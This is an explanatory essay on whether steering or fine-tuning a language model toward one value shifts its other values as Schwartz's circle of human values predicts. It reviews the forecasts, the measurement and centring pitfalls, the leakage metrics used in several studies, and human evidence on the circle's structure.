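# Testing whether value edits in language models spill over as Schwartz's circle of values predicts

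## What does the circle of values predict when one value is edited?

The theory of basic human values describes what people treat as important in life and how those priorities fit together. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed it from the late 1980s onward. Its best-known claim is that values form a circle, in which people who prize one value tend also to prize the values next to it and to give less weight to the values across from it. Researchers now also apply the circle to language models, the programs trained on large amounts of text that run chatbots. When someone prompts or retrains a model to express one value more strongly, its answers on other values often change too. The circle predicts that the model will express neighboring values more strongly and opposite values less strongly.

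The forecast comes in weaker and stronger versions, and a model can pass one while failing another.

### Ten values, later nineteen

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. He distinguishes ten. In order around the circle:

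- self-direction: independent thought and action
- stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge
- hedonism: pleasure for oneself
- achievement: personal success by social standards
- power: status, and control over people and resources
- security: safety and stability, of society and of oneself
- conformity: restraint of impulses that might upset others or break norms
- tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion
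- benevolence: the welfare of people one deals with often
- universalism: tolerance and protection for all people and for nature

After universalism the circle closes at self-direction.

Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible because they share a motive. Power sits between achievement and security. It shares with achievement the aim of social superiority and esteem, and with security the aim of limiting uncertainty by controlling relationships and resources. Schwartz's overview of the theory, *Basic Human Values*, adds that pursuing one such value helps a person pursue the other, since personal success tends to strengthen authority and authority tends to strengthen success. Opposite values conflict when a person acts on them. Someone can care about both achievement and benevolence without contradiction, but pursuing success is likely to get in the way of helping those who need help,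 so the two sit across from each other.

Schwartz also sorts the values into four higher-order groups, which form two opposing pairs on the circle. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (achievement and power) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

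The borders between the ten values were always somewhat arbitrary, since the theory treats motives as a continuum around the circle. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) therefore divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. It left stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition whole. It split self-direction into thought and action, power into dominance over people and control of resources, and security into personal and societal. It also split conformity into following rules and not upsetting others, benevolence into caring and dependability, and universalism into concern for all people, protection of nature and tolerance. Finally, it added face, the upkeep of one's public image, between power and security, and humility between conformity and benevolence. Most work on language models uses this longer list or something close to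 it.

### Edits, targets and spillover

A *value edit* is any change meant to make a model express one value more or less. It can be a prompt, further training, a change to individual neurons, or a *steering vector*, which is a direction added to the model's internal activations while it runs. The *target value* is the value the edit is meant to change, and *spillover* is any change in the other values. An edit's *shift vector* lists the change in every value's score, calculated as the edited score minus the baseline score. An *edit-by-value matrix* stacks the shift vectors for many edits, with one row for each value edited.

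Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, built a matrix of this kind. They steered a model toward each of 20 values in turn, then gave it questions with two possible answers, one expressing a value and one neutral. For every value, they recorded how much more or less often the model picked the answer expressing it than it had without steering. Of the resulting 400 cells, the 20 on the diagonal show whether steering moved the model toward the target value, and the other 380 show spillover. They predicted, as most people would from the circle, that the target's neighbours would gain and its opposites would lose.

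### Where the values sit

Any description more exact than "neighbours" and "opposites" requires giving each value a position on the circle. The ten values are usually spaced evenly, 36 degrees apart. The *angular distance* between two values is the shorter angle between them, so it runs from 0 to 180 degrees. Achievement and security are 36 degrees from power, hedonism and conformity 72, stimulation and tradition 108, self-direction and benevolence 144, and universalism 180.

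Schwartz never claimed that the values are evenly spaced. In his drawing of the ten values, tradition lies outside conformity in the same wedge, because both ask people to subordinate themselves to what society expects. Taken literally, the drawing has nine directions, 40 degrees apart. Universalism and self-direction are then equally far from power, at 160 degrees, and benevolence moves closer to it, at 120 degrees. Researchers who give tradition its own wedge have to choose which side of conformity to put it on, and Schwartz's own lists differ on this.

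In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) formally distinguish two kinds of *circumplex*, a circular ordering in which similarity falls as the angle between two items grows. One kind has equal gaps between neighbours, and the other allows unequal gaps. They assign Schwartz's theory to the second kind because it specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them. The human data they pooled do have uneven gaps. In two of their better-fitting groups of samples, power and security were further apart than the theory's drawing suggests, while self-direction, stimulation and hedonism were close together. Schwartz and colleagues also warn in a footnote that the distances may not be equal, so the value directly opposite another on the circle is not necessarily the one that conflicts with it most.

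### Three forecasts for one edit

Suppose an edit raises power. The weakest prediction is that neighbouring values rise and opposing values fall (*signs*). A stronger one is that the further a value lies from power, the lower its shift (*order*). The strongest is that the shifts follow a cosine curve, which peaks at power, crosses zero a quarter of the way round the circle and reaches its lowest point directly opposite (*shape*). The table gives the predictions for five of the ten values, assuming equal spacing around the circle. The last column shows each shift relative to the average shift of all ten values, scaled so that power's is +1.00.

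| Value | Distance from power | Signs | Order | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 36° | rises | level with security, below power | +0.81 |
| Security | 36° | rises | level with achievement, below power | +0.81 |
| Stimulation | 108° | no forecast | below achievement and security | −0.31 |
| Benevolence | 144° | falls | below stimulation | −0.81 |
| Universalism | 180° | falls | lowest of all | −1.00 |

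The sign forecast is easy to satisfy. It makes four predictions here, and four coin flips would get them all right one time in sixteen. It makes no prediction about stimulation, which is neither a neighbour of power nor in the opposing group. The order forecast covers all nine remaining values. If every ranking of them were equally likely, the chance of getting the predicted order would be one in 22,680, counting values at the same distance as interchangeable. Real shifts are not random, so that figure overstates how impressive a perfect ranking would be, but it gives an idea of how much more the order forecast rules out.

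The shifts can follow the predicted order without having the predicted signs, though. An edit might make a model rate every value higher, with power rising most and universalism least. The order would then be perfect even though no value fell. Subtracting the average shift fixes part of this, because the edited value must then come out positive and the values opposite it negative. But if power rises a lot and everything else barely moves, its neighbours, achievement and security, can end up below the average and so come out negative when they were predicted to rise.

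The cosine also predicts how large each change should be. Benevolence should fall about as much as achievement rises, and stimulation should fall by a bit less than a third of power's gain. An edit could match the other two forecasts but not this one if, for example, the neighbouring values rose sharply and all values more than 90 degrees away fell by nearly the same small amount.

The shape forecast depends heavily on how the values are spaced, more than the table suggests. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) spaces the refined 19 values evenly around the circle for the related task of detecting values in text. Each step is then about 19 degrees, rather than the 36 degrees of an evenly spaced ten-value circle. Because 19 is odd, no value has an exact opposite, and the largest possible distance is about 171 degrees. If power–dominance is edited, stimulation is only three steps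 away, at 57 degrees, so the cosine predicts that it should rise by roughly half as much as the target. On the ten-value circle, it should fall. The two benevolence values become the most distant from power–dominance, and the three universalism values lie between 114 and 152 degrees away.

The two calculations differ because the refined theory split most of the values on the conservation and self-transcendence side but left stimulation, hedonism and achievement whole, so even spacing squeezes those three into a narrower arc. The 20-value circle that Abootorabi and colleagues use, with steps of 18 degrees, has the same property. A rise in stimulation after a power edit would therefore count for the theory on one list and against it on the other. Anyone testing the shape forecast has to fix the positions before seeing the shifts, and should ideally check whether the result holds under a different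 reasonable spacing.

### How much of this did Schwartz claim?

Schwartz's own prediction is about variables outside the value system, such as a political attitude or a person's age. Schwartz argues that associations with the variable should become less and less positive in both directions around the circle, from the value with the most positive association to the value with the least positive association.

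Schwartz's worked example compares the values of 151 Jewish schoolteachers in Israel with their readiness for social contact with Arabs. The correlation was highest for universalism, at .40. In one direction around the circle, the correlations were .32 for self-direction, .12 for stimulation, .10 for hedonism, .12 for achievement, .05 for power, −.31 for security and −.41 for tradition, the lowest. In the other direction, they fell from universalism through benevolence (.13) and conformity (−.19) to tradition. This order matches his prediction, except that the correlation for achievement is slightly too high.

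Schwartz had good reasons for expecting tradition to have the lowest correlation here, since contact exposes people to customs that differ from their own. But tradition is only three steps from universalism in this ordering. A cosine with its peak at universalism would put the low point at power, where the correlation was slightly positive, so the pattern does not fit that curve. Schwartz's claim is a looser version of the order forecast than the table's, because it lets the subject matter determine the high and low points, while the table always puts the low point opposite the target.

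Later work makes the sine wave an explicit prediction. Zacharopoulos, Hanel and colleagues, in *Nonlinear Associations between Human Values and Neuroanatomy*, read the model as implying that correlations with an outside variable follow a sine wave, and looked for one in the brain scans of 85 students. Hanel, Zacharopoulos and colleagues, in *Detecting sinusoidal patterns from circumplex models of psychological constructs*, say more cautiously that such models "may yield" a sinusoidal pattern. The caution seems right, because a circular order with uneven gaps does not entail a cosine. If a language model's shifts do not follow a cosine, that alone does not contradict Schwartz.

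### From differences between people to a change in one model

All three forecasts assume that a pattern in how people differ from one another also predicts how a single system changes when it is edited. This assumption is not part of the theory. Schwartz found the circle by having 25,863 people in 44 countries rate how important 56 specific values were to them, and then correlating the ratings across the people in each sample. Huismans and van Schuur explain that two values are neighbours on a map of such correlations when respondents tend to deviate from the average on both in the same way.

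Comparing households can give the wrong sign for what happens when one of them changes its budget. Households that spend more on food also tend to spend more on holidays, because they have more money. But a single household that spends more on food this month has less left for its holiday.

Schwartz's explanation of the circle supports extending his claim to edits, because the explanation is about individuals. Values conflict because one person cannot easily pursue both. If that is why the circle exists, raising a value in one person should lower its opposites in the same person, though whether this happens when people's values change is an empirical question. A weaker argument treats "edited or not" as the outside variable in Schwartz's claim, so that each value's association with it is simply its shift. But his outside variables are attitudes and circumstances that people already have,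 whereas an edit is an experimenter's intervention.

This explanation applies less well to language models. A model choosing between two written answers does not have to divide limited time between ambition and kindness. It may still have learned the circle from text by people whose values are related in this way, so that an edit that increases talk of power also increases talk of achievement. That would explain why neighbouring values rise, but it is less clear that it would explain why opposing values fall, so the predicted fall is the more informative half of the prediction. Abootorabi and colleagues argue instead that a steering vector that captures the meaning of a value should also preserve its relations to other values. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this, because the vectors come from a model's activations and not from any explicit encoding of human values.

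Some of the evidence on language models is also between-people evidence. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) told models to answer a 57-item values questionnaire as a person who holds a particular value, for example someone who obeys all rules and laws. Each of these prompts is a value edit. Across 300 such personas per model, the correlations between values were close to those in human samples. But these correlations show only how values vary together from one persona to the next. They cannot show whether a persona built around power scores lower on benevolence than the unprompted model, because subtracting that model's scores from every persona's would leave the correlations unchanged.

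## How are the value shifts measured, and what distorts their pattern?

What a shift vector means depends on how the researcher scored the values, and on which averages they subtracted afterwards.

### Questionnaires, choices and open answers

The standard questionnaire for the 19 values is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It has 57 items, three per value, and each describes a person in one sentence. A hedonism item, for example, might describe someone to whom having a good time is important. Respondents rate how similar the person is to themselves. *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values*, which used a Russian translation, gives a six-point scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A value's score is the mean of its three ratings. Because the ratings are whole numbers, scores from single runs can differ only in steps of a third of a point.

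*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports an average internal consistency of .72 for the 19 scores, with a range of .48 to .84. These figures measure how well a value's three items agree across people, not whether the items will move together when someone edits a model.

In the two-option test of Abootorabi and colleagues, each question sets one value against a neutral answer, so the model never chooses between power and benevolence. An edit that only made the model prefer opinionated answers to neutral ones would raise every score. A fall in benevolence would mean only that the model chose neutral answers more often, not that it chose selfish ones more often.

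Having a model answer in its own words is closer to how people use chatbots. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write 100 questions for each of the ten values. One question is whether a woman should work towards a partnership at her firm or make a career change that excites her. A second model, the judge, labels each answer as prioritising the value or not, and the score is the percentage of answers that do.

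The judge adds errors of its own, including a tendency to confuse neighbouring values. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several models to rate 10,000 texts per value on a scale from −10 to +10. The models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value 48% of the time. This fell to 29% when they ranked texts against each other, so Kim and colleagues have the judge rank each answer among five reference texts of known strength and convert its rank into a score. Ranking is an improvement, but 29% is still a lot of disagreement when testing whether a value rose or fell.

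Some researchers combine instruments. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a portrait questionnaire to elicit value profiles and a judge model to assess how strongly answers express a value. It also states that targeting a value moves the answers towards its neighbours and away from its opposites. Checking that claim requires the shift in every value, including whether it rose or fell.

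### Did the edit move its target?

If an edit meant to raise power doesn't change it, the edit's effects on other values are not evidence about power. This can easily happen. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) gave models an older 21-item portrait questionnaire and added the name of a value to the prompt. Names of unrelated values changed the answers more than the name of the value that the item measured. The models, which included Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are now old, and a single word is a weak edit that gives a model much less information than the persona prompts of Rozen and colleagues.

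An edit can also shift something narrower than the value it targets. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for examples of people who prize security, the examples contained many words such as "online", "digital" and "financial", which rarely appeared in the counterexamples. A steering vector built from these examples would partly encode digital security. Jin and colleagues fixed this by having GPT-4o rewrite each example to express the opposite value in the same setting.

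Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, ran two checks that other researchers could copy. They trained three models to give the lowest rating to statements expressing one value, then tested them on statements absent from the training data. Ratings of the target value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on a six-point scale, averaged over the ten values. They also trained a control model on the same prompts without changing any ratings. Comparing the edited model with this control separates the effect of the value edit from the effect of further training.

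The other values changed by only 0.18 to 0.56 points on average. This is poor evidence against spillover, because the models were trained to keep their old ratings for those values. The averages also can't be used to test the circle, because Nie and colleagues averaged absolute changes, so a rise of 0.3 and a fall of 0.3 count the same.

The conformity results show why the target check should use the same instrument as the spillover test. Conformity scores fell on the questionnaire, as intended. But when the three models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the verdicts of all three moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues traced this partly to wording, since most of the conformity statements were about following rules and holding back. Rewriting the statements as active goals turned the effect positive in every model.

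### Floors and ceilings

A value that starts at 5.7 on a six-point scale can rise by only 0.3, however strong the edit. Nie and colleagues found that their models already rated most values highly before training, and suggest this as one reason why training a value upwards had weaker effects than training it downwards. In Kim and colleagues' study, security also started high and mostly shifted down.

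The limits of the 1-to-6 scale can change the order of the shifts as well as their size. Suppose an edit towards universalism would raise benevolence, its neighbour, by 0.8 and stimulation, which is twice as far away on the circle, by 0.4. If benevolence starts at 5.7 and stimulation at 4, the measured shifts are 0.3 and 0.4, so the more distant value appears to gain more. Similarly, if power starts at 1.4, it can fall by only 0.4, so the value that should fall the most may appear to fall only a little.

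Editing each value in both directions helps, since a value with no room to rise usually has room to fall. For percentage scores, researchers can also compare log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of "yes" answers to "no" answers. On this scale, a fall from 6% to 3% is a change of −0.72, while a fall from 50% to 47% is a change of −0.12. But if a score falls to zero, rescaling can't show how much further it would have fallen.

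### Centring, and the opposition it creates

Psychologists usually centre value ratings before analysing them. *AI and My Values* (2026) follows the normal procedure for the PVQ-RR, subtracting a person's mean rating over all 57 items from each of that person's value scores. Some people rate everything highly, and Schwartz argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so what matters is a value's importance relative to the others. The same reasoning applies to a model that rates everything higher after an edit.

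Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, examined how centring affects human data. In six samples, people's mean ratings correlated at .978 to .995 with the first principal component of their value scores, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between people. Centring therefore removes almost exactly the largest pattern in the data. It also tends to shrink positive correlations and strengthen negative ones. They cite a meta-analysis in which power correlated with agreeableness at −.25 in raw ratings and −.57 in centred ones. They doubt that a person's mean rating reflects only how that person uses the scale, since it predicted well-being. They leave open whether researchers should centre.

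Centring shift vectors creates a more basic problem, because it can make unchanged values appear to fall. If an edit raises its target by 1 and leaves the other nine values unchanged, the average shift is 0.1, so centring puts the target at +0.9 and each of the others at −0.1. In general, if the target rises by *t* among *n* values and nothing else moves, centring puts the target at *t*(1 − 1/*n*) and every other value at −*t*/*n*. With 19 values, each false fall is smaller, at about 0.05 for each point the target gains, but there are 18 of them instead of nine.

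Centred shifts always add up to zero, so if the target's shift is positive, the other nine must average below zero, even if none of those values fell. A negative centred score for universalism after a power edit is therefore not evidence that universalism fell. However, centring cannot create differences among the other nine values. In the example, all nine, including achievement and universalism, end up at −0.1. If universalism is well below achievement after centring, it was just as far below in the raw shifts.

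The simplest safeguard is to report both centred and uncentred scores. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) studied how talking to language models changes people's own value priorities. It reports uncentred means and shifts in the overall mean rating alongside centred scores, because centred scores can fall when the overall mean rises even if the uncentred scores barely change. Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), recommends centred scores for some analyses but not others.

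### Centring a whole matrix

With an edit-by-value matrix, researchers can subtract two sets of averages. A row's mean shows how much one edit raised or lowered values in general, and a column's mean shows how much one value moves whatever the edit. Two-way centring removes both:

centred shift = shift − row mean − column mean + mean of the whole matrix

The last term goes back in because the row and column means both contain it.

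This correction removes two distortions. Some edits make a model more emphatic about everything, and some values rise under almost any edit, perhaps because they start low and have more room to rise. The remaining shift is closer to what the circle predicts, because it measures how far an edit moved a particular value beyond that edit's average effect on all values and that value's average shift across all edits.

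It does not remove the false falls, however. If ten edits each raise their own target by 1 and change nothing else, every row and column mean is 0.1, as is the overall mean, so the targets again come out at 0.9 and everything else at −0.1. It is better to estimate the row and column effects from the spillover cells alone. The false falls then disappear, because the spillover cells were all zero to begin with.

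Subtracting column means also removes the unedited model's score for each value, because that score is the same in every row. The result would be identical if the researcher had never measured the unedited model, which is useful when the baseline measurement is noisy. But a two-way centred matrix only shows how the edits differ from one another, so it cannot show whether any of them pushed benevolence below its original level.

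The method also needs edits from all around the circle. If a study edits only power and achievement, and universalism falls by the same amount under both, subtracting the column mean reduces that fall to zero, even though it is real and predicted.

Abootorabi and colleagues similarly subtract the average of all 20 steering vectors from each one before measuring the angles between them. If the original vectors were equally long and at right angles to one another, this would change the cosine similarity of every pair from 0 to −1/19, or about −0.05. This doesn't produce a circular order, because every pair changes equally, but it means a slightly negative similarity between two values isn't evidence that they conflict.

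### The value leakage study

In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured spillover among the ten values in order to reduce it. They compared two editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ConVA, developed by Jin and colleagues, adds a steering vector just strong enough that a classifier reading the model's activations detects the target value. NeVA, the paper's own method, selects the roughly 3% of neurons in the model's middle layers whose outputs point most strongly along or against the value's direction, then strengthens or weakens each one. Editing the same number of random neurons left the target scores close to the unedited model's, which is good evidence that NeVA's choice of neurons matters.

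Each edited model answered the 100 open questions for every value, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. For an edit to value *i* and its effect on another value *j*, Yang and colleagues calculate:

- shift = score of *j* after editing *i* − score of *j* in the unedited model
- leakage = the shift if it is positive, and zero otherwise
- normalized leakage = leakage ÷ the gain in *j* when *j* is itself the target

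Normalized leakage, averaged over the 90 spillover cells, was 0.673 for ConVA and about 40% lower, at 0.402, for NeVA. With ConVA, a value rose on average about two thirds as much when another value was the target as when it was the target itself.

I think the 40% partly reflects the two methods' different denominators, not only a reduction in spillover. The score for achievement was 6% in the unedited model, 28% after ConVA and 52% after NeVA, so the gains were 22 and 46 points. The same 10-point leak into achievement would therefore count as 0.45 for ConVA and 0.22 for NeVA. ConVA's gains on power and conformity were small or negligible, which can make the ratio very large. To make the comparison fair, Yang and colleagues also switched off ConVA's gate, which withholds steering from prompts unrelated to the target value, but the gate might well have prevented some of the leakage.

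For each of Schwartz's four higher-order groups, they then added up the leakage it received and calculated what share came from edits to each of the four. With ConVA, the leakage came from all over the circle. With NeVA, most of it came from edits to values in the same group, which fits the prediction that related values rise together.

The leakage formula sets every negative shift to zero, so it cannot test the prediction that editing a value lowers the values opposite it on the circle. Leakage would be zero whether editing power made universalism fall sharply or left it unchanged. Random error also inflates leakage, because upward errors count towards it and downward errors do not cancel them.

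Going back to the signed shifts would help only partly. The judge has to answer "No" whenever a reply shows signs of weighing pros and cons, which chatbots tend to do with such questions. This rule probably explains much of the 6% score for achievement, which leaves that score almost no room to fall. The rule may also create another source of leakage, because an edit that only made the model more decisive would raise its scores on many values at once. In the published example of the instructions for achievement, the judge also has to check whether the answer "reflects a strong preference for security". If the actual runs used that wording, some of the apparent leakage from security into achievement came from the judge's instructions.

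### An invented Power edit

The table below shows invented shifts, in points on a six-point scale, for an edit that raises power. The distances assume ten evenly spaced values, and the last column applies the leakage rule before normalization.

| Value | Distance from power | Raw shift | Centred shift | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0° | +1.5 | +1.43 | target |
| Achievement | 36° | +0.6 | +0.53 | 0.6 |
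| Security | 36° | +0.2 | +0.13 | 0.2 |
| Hedonism | 72° | +0.3 | +0.23 | 0.3 |
| Conformity | 72° | −0.1 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Stimulation | 108° | +0.1 | +0.03 | 0.1 |
| Tradition | 108° | −0.2 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Self-direction | 144° | −0.1 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 144° | −0.7 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Universalism | 180° | −0.9 | −0.97 | 0 |

Centring changes little here, because the rises and falls nearly cancel and the average shift is only 0.07. Suppose a second edit produced the same rises, but the five negative shifts were all zero. Its leakage would still total 1.2 points. Its average shift would be 0.27, so centring would put benevolence and universalism at −0.27 each, although neither had moved. Only the raw shifts would show that the second edit didn't lower power's opposites.

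## How well does the circle describe people?

The invented power edit follows the circle imperfectly, since hedonism gains more than security even though hedonism is twice as far from power. Whether this mismatch should count against the theory depends on how closely people follow the circle, because it would be unreasonable to hold a language model to a higher standard.

### The circle across cultures

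Most human samples produce something like Schwartz's circle, but very few reproduce it exactly. Researchers usually draw a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together, then count how many neighbouring values must swap places for the map to match the theory. Bardi, Lee and colleagues note in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* that only one of the 40 samples Schwartz examined in 1992 matched perfectly. For the 19-value version of the theory, Schwartz and colleagues tested 15 samples from 10 countries and concluded that the maps "largely" support the predicted order.

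Confirmatory factor analysis is a stricter test, because the researcher states in advance which questions measure which value and then checks whether the answers correlate accordingly. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers who applied it to the European Social Survey's 21-item values questionnaire could separate only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring pairs. This does little damage to a theory in which values shade into one another, and the questionnaire has only about two questions per value. However, these data can't be used to check the order of the merged values around the circle.

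Steinmetz and colleagues found that the fit also varies a lot between samples. They sorted their pooled correlation tables into eight clusters, and only three had both a good statistical fit and an adequate match to the theory.

In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed 53,472 people's answers to 32 language versions of the longer PVQ-RR questionnaire. Of the 19 values, it measured 15 reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups. The other two had noisy scores in much of the world, so when a single value appears in the wrong place on the circle, the cause may be the questionnaire.

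### An experiment that edited people's values

*Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) describes something close to a value edit on people. In the first of its five experiments, 175 students at Cardiff University ranked 16 values, four from each of Schwartz's higher-order groups. In four of the five conditions, the researchers then showed students a made-up ranking and presented it as the average at their university. Each of these conditions had a different group's values in the top four places. The students read an explanation of why their peers prized these values and wrote their own explanation. Students in the control condition instead memorised terms from a passage about memory. Finally, everyone ranked 16 new values, again four from each group.

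Two details of this design are worth copying. None of the new values had appeared in the made-up ranking, so a student who moved social justice up after reading about loyalty and equality was not copying its position from it. The made-up ranking also gave opposing values an average place of 10.5 and unrelated values an average of 10 or 11, so the opposing values did not look especially unpopular.

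The results form a small matrix of edits by values. Each figure is the average number of places a group of values rose or fell, after Maio and colleagues excluded nine students who had become suspicious.

| Values promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
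| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

In every condition, the promoted group of values rose, the opposing group fell by nearly as much or slightly more, and the other two groups did not differ significantly from the control condition. The rise and the fall are both very large effects for psychology. If the conditions were about equal in size, the reported test statistics imply that each was roughly two standard deviations.

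Rankings have the same drawback as centred scores, because a value can rise only if another falls. But if the 2.34-place rise in self-transcendence had pushed the other three groups down equally, each would have fallen 0.78 places. Instead, self-enhancement fell 2.60 places and the other two groups hardly moved. Maio and colleagues similarly argue that ranking alone cannot explain why it was the opposing values that fell. We cannot tell from the rankings whether the students came to care less about wealth and authority in absolute terms, or only relative to other values.

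The experiment supports the sign forecast and suggests that values a quarter of the way round the circle change little. With only four groups, it can't show much about finer order, such as whether achievement gains more than hedonism when power rises. The method was also heavy-handed, as Maio and colleagues acknowledge, and they measured the changes only shortly afterwards. Some students may have given the answers that seemed popular at their university, although few voiced suspicion.

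### Priming values and watching behaviour

In the other four experiments, the researchers only brought values to mind, by having students unscramble sentences or memorise words, and then measured behaviour. The last experiment is the most informative because it measured two behaviours for each value. Students who had memorised achievement words scored 0.88 standard deviations higher than a control group on a word search, then offered 0.60 standard deviations less time to an experimenter who needed unpaid volunteers. Benevolence words increased the time offered by 0.98 standard deviations and lowered word-search scores by 0.37, though the second effect was not quite significant (p = .07).

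The results for the other falls were mixed. In one experiment, students took a quiz and could request more information about the answers. Those primed with security words requested it for 24% of the questions they couldn't answer, compared with 36% in the control group and 46% among those primed with self-direction words. In another experiment, students were given a leaky pen and sticky crayons, and those primed with self-direction were slower to ask for a new pen or reach for the wipes than those primed with security. In both experiments, the two primed groups clearly differed from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Tradition words did make students more willing than the control group to admit to bad qualities, and stimulation words made them less willing, but neither changed how students rated their good qualities.

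Priming studies from this period have a poor record of replication, so the first experiment deserves more weight. As the pen and quiz results illustrate, a difference between two edits does not show that either edit lowered a value.

### Changes over months and years

Outside a laboratory, many events push on a person's values at once. Bardi and colleagues studied this kind of change by measuring the values of four groups twice:

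- 811 pupils at schools in and around Germany, nine months apart
- 129 British students, a year apart
- 119 British students, three months apart
- 135 Australian adults, two years apart

Bardi and colleagues subtracted each person's first scores from their second to get a shift vector. They then mapped the values by how their shifts correlated across people.

The maps resembled the circle, with some consistent errors. Universalism and benevolence swapped places in three of the four studies, because people whose universalism rose tended to fall in self-direction, although the circle places those two values next to each other. Among the students measured three months apart, changes in stimulation and hedonism, also neighbours, correlated at −.26. In the year-long student study, achievement was so near the middle of the map that it had no clear direction.

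The circle also accounted for only part of the change, as the two main dimensions explained 33% to 36% of the variance in people's shifts. With ten values, the two largest dimensions must explain at least 20%, and in a sample of 120 people chance would push that figure higher. Much of the remaining variance is probably measurement error, but it clearly leaves room for people to change in ways the circle does not predict.

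In their first experiment, Maio and colleagues tried to change one group of values and recorded what happened to the rest, which is like reading along one row of an edit-by-value matrix. Bardi and colleagues asked whether two values tend to rise and fall together over many different histories, which is like comparing two columns. A model could do well on the column comparison even if some of its edits had effects quite unlike those the circle predicts.

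### Does the circle exist within one person?

Both kinds of study combine results from many people, whereas an edit changes a single model. Psychologists long assumed that the circle also exists within each person. *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists Gollan and Witte (2014) and Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2015) as the first to test this assumption in adults. Both teams concluded that it was correct.

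Gollan and Witte computed rank correlations between each person's scores and ten ideal profiles. Each profile is a wave that peaks at one of the ten values and is lowest at the opposite value. The highest of the ten correlations measures how well the circle describes that person, and a correlation below .50 counts as a poor fit. Collins and colleagues applied the same method to Australian children aged 5 to 12 and reported that the circle was evident in individual children as well as in the whole sample.

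The .50 threshold is lenient because only the best of ten correlations counts. Roughly a third of people would pass even if their ten scores were in random order. People also largely agree about which values matter. The children in this study gave their highest average score to caring for others and their lowest to power over people, which lie far apart on the circle. Any child with fairly typical priorities would therefore fit one of the waves reasonably well, whether or not power and benevolence conflict in that child's mind. A shift vector avoids this second problem because subtracting the baseline removes the priorities from before the edit.

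Borg, Bardi and Schwartz used a different model, which places people and values on the same map so that each person lies close to the values they prize. The model doesn't assume a circle, which makes the circles they found more persuasive. But both methods describe a person's priorities at one moment, so they don't show what happens to the other values when one changes.

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, repeatedly asked 374 people about the values behind what they were doing, collecting reports on 13,873 everyday acts. The circle appeared only for acts people had chosen freely. This fits Schwartz's explanation of the circle, and is another reason to doubt that the circle carries over to language models, which mostly act on instructions.

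*Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) compared people's general priorities with the values behind their everyday acts, both across people and within each person. All four resulting structures partly matched the circle. The dispute is therefore more about how much circular structure individuals have, and what produces it, than about whether they have any.

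The circle may come partly from the meanings of the value words. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to judge how similar values are in meaning, for example by sorting them into piles. The resulting maps broadly matched Schwartz's circle, both across participants and within individual participants. Someone can know that power and ambition are related ideas without caring about either, so a circle in one person's judgements need not come from conflicts between that person's own goals.

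For a single edited model, Maio's first experiment is the most relevant human evidence, because it tried to change chosen values and measured others before and after. A fair standard based on it is that related values rise, opposing values fall, and values about 90 degrees away change little. The longitudinal studies suggest allowing some errors in the finer order, so a model in which universalism and benevolence swap positions after an edit fits the circle no worse than people do. Neither set of studies establishes that human shifts follow a cosine across all ten values, so a model that fails that test may still resemble people.

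### Values in people's conversations

Recent evidence also comes from what people write to each other. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) collected 79 chat logs from 18 people and split them into conversations at every gap of more than two hours. They scored how strongly the participant expressed each of the ten values in each conversation, adjusted the scores for differences between participants, and correlated every pair of values. The average correlation fell steadily with distance on the circle, from 0.26 for adjacent values to −0.17 for opposing ones.

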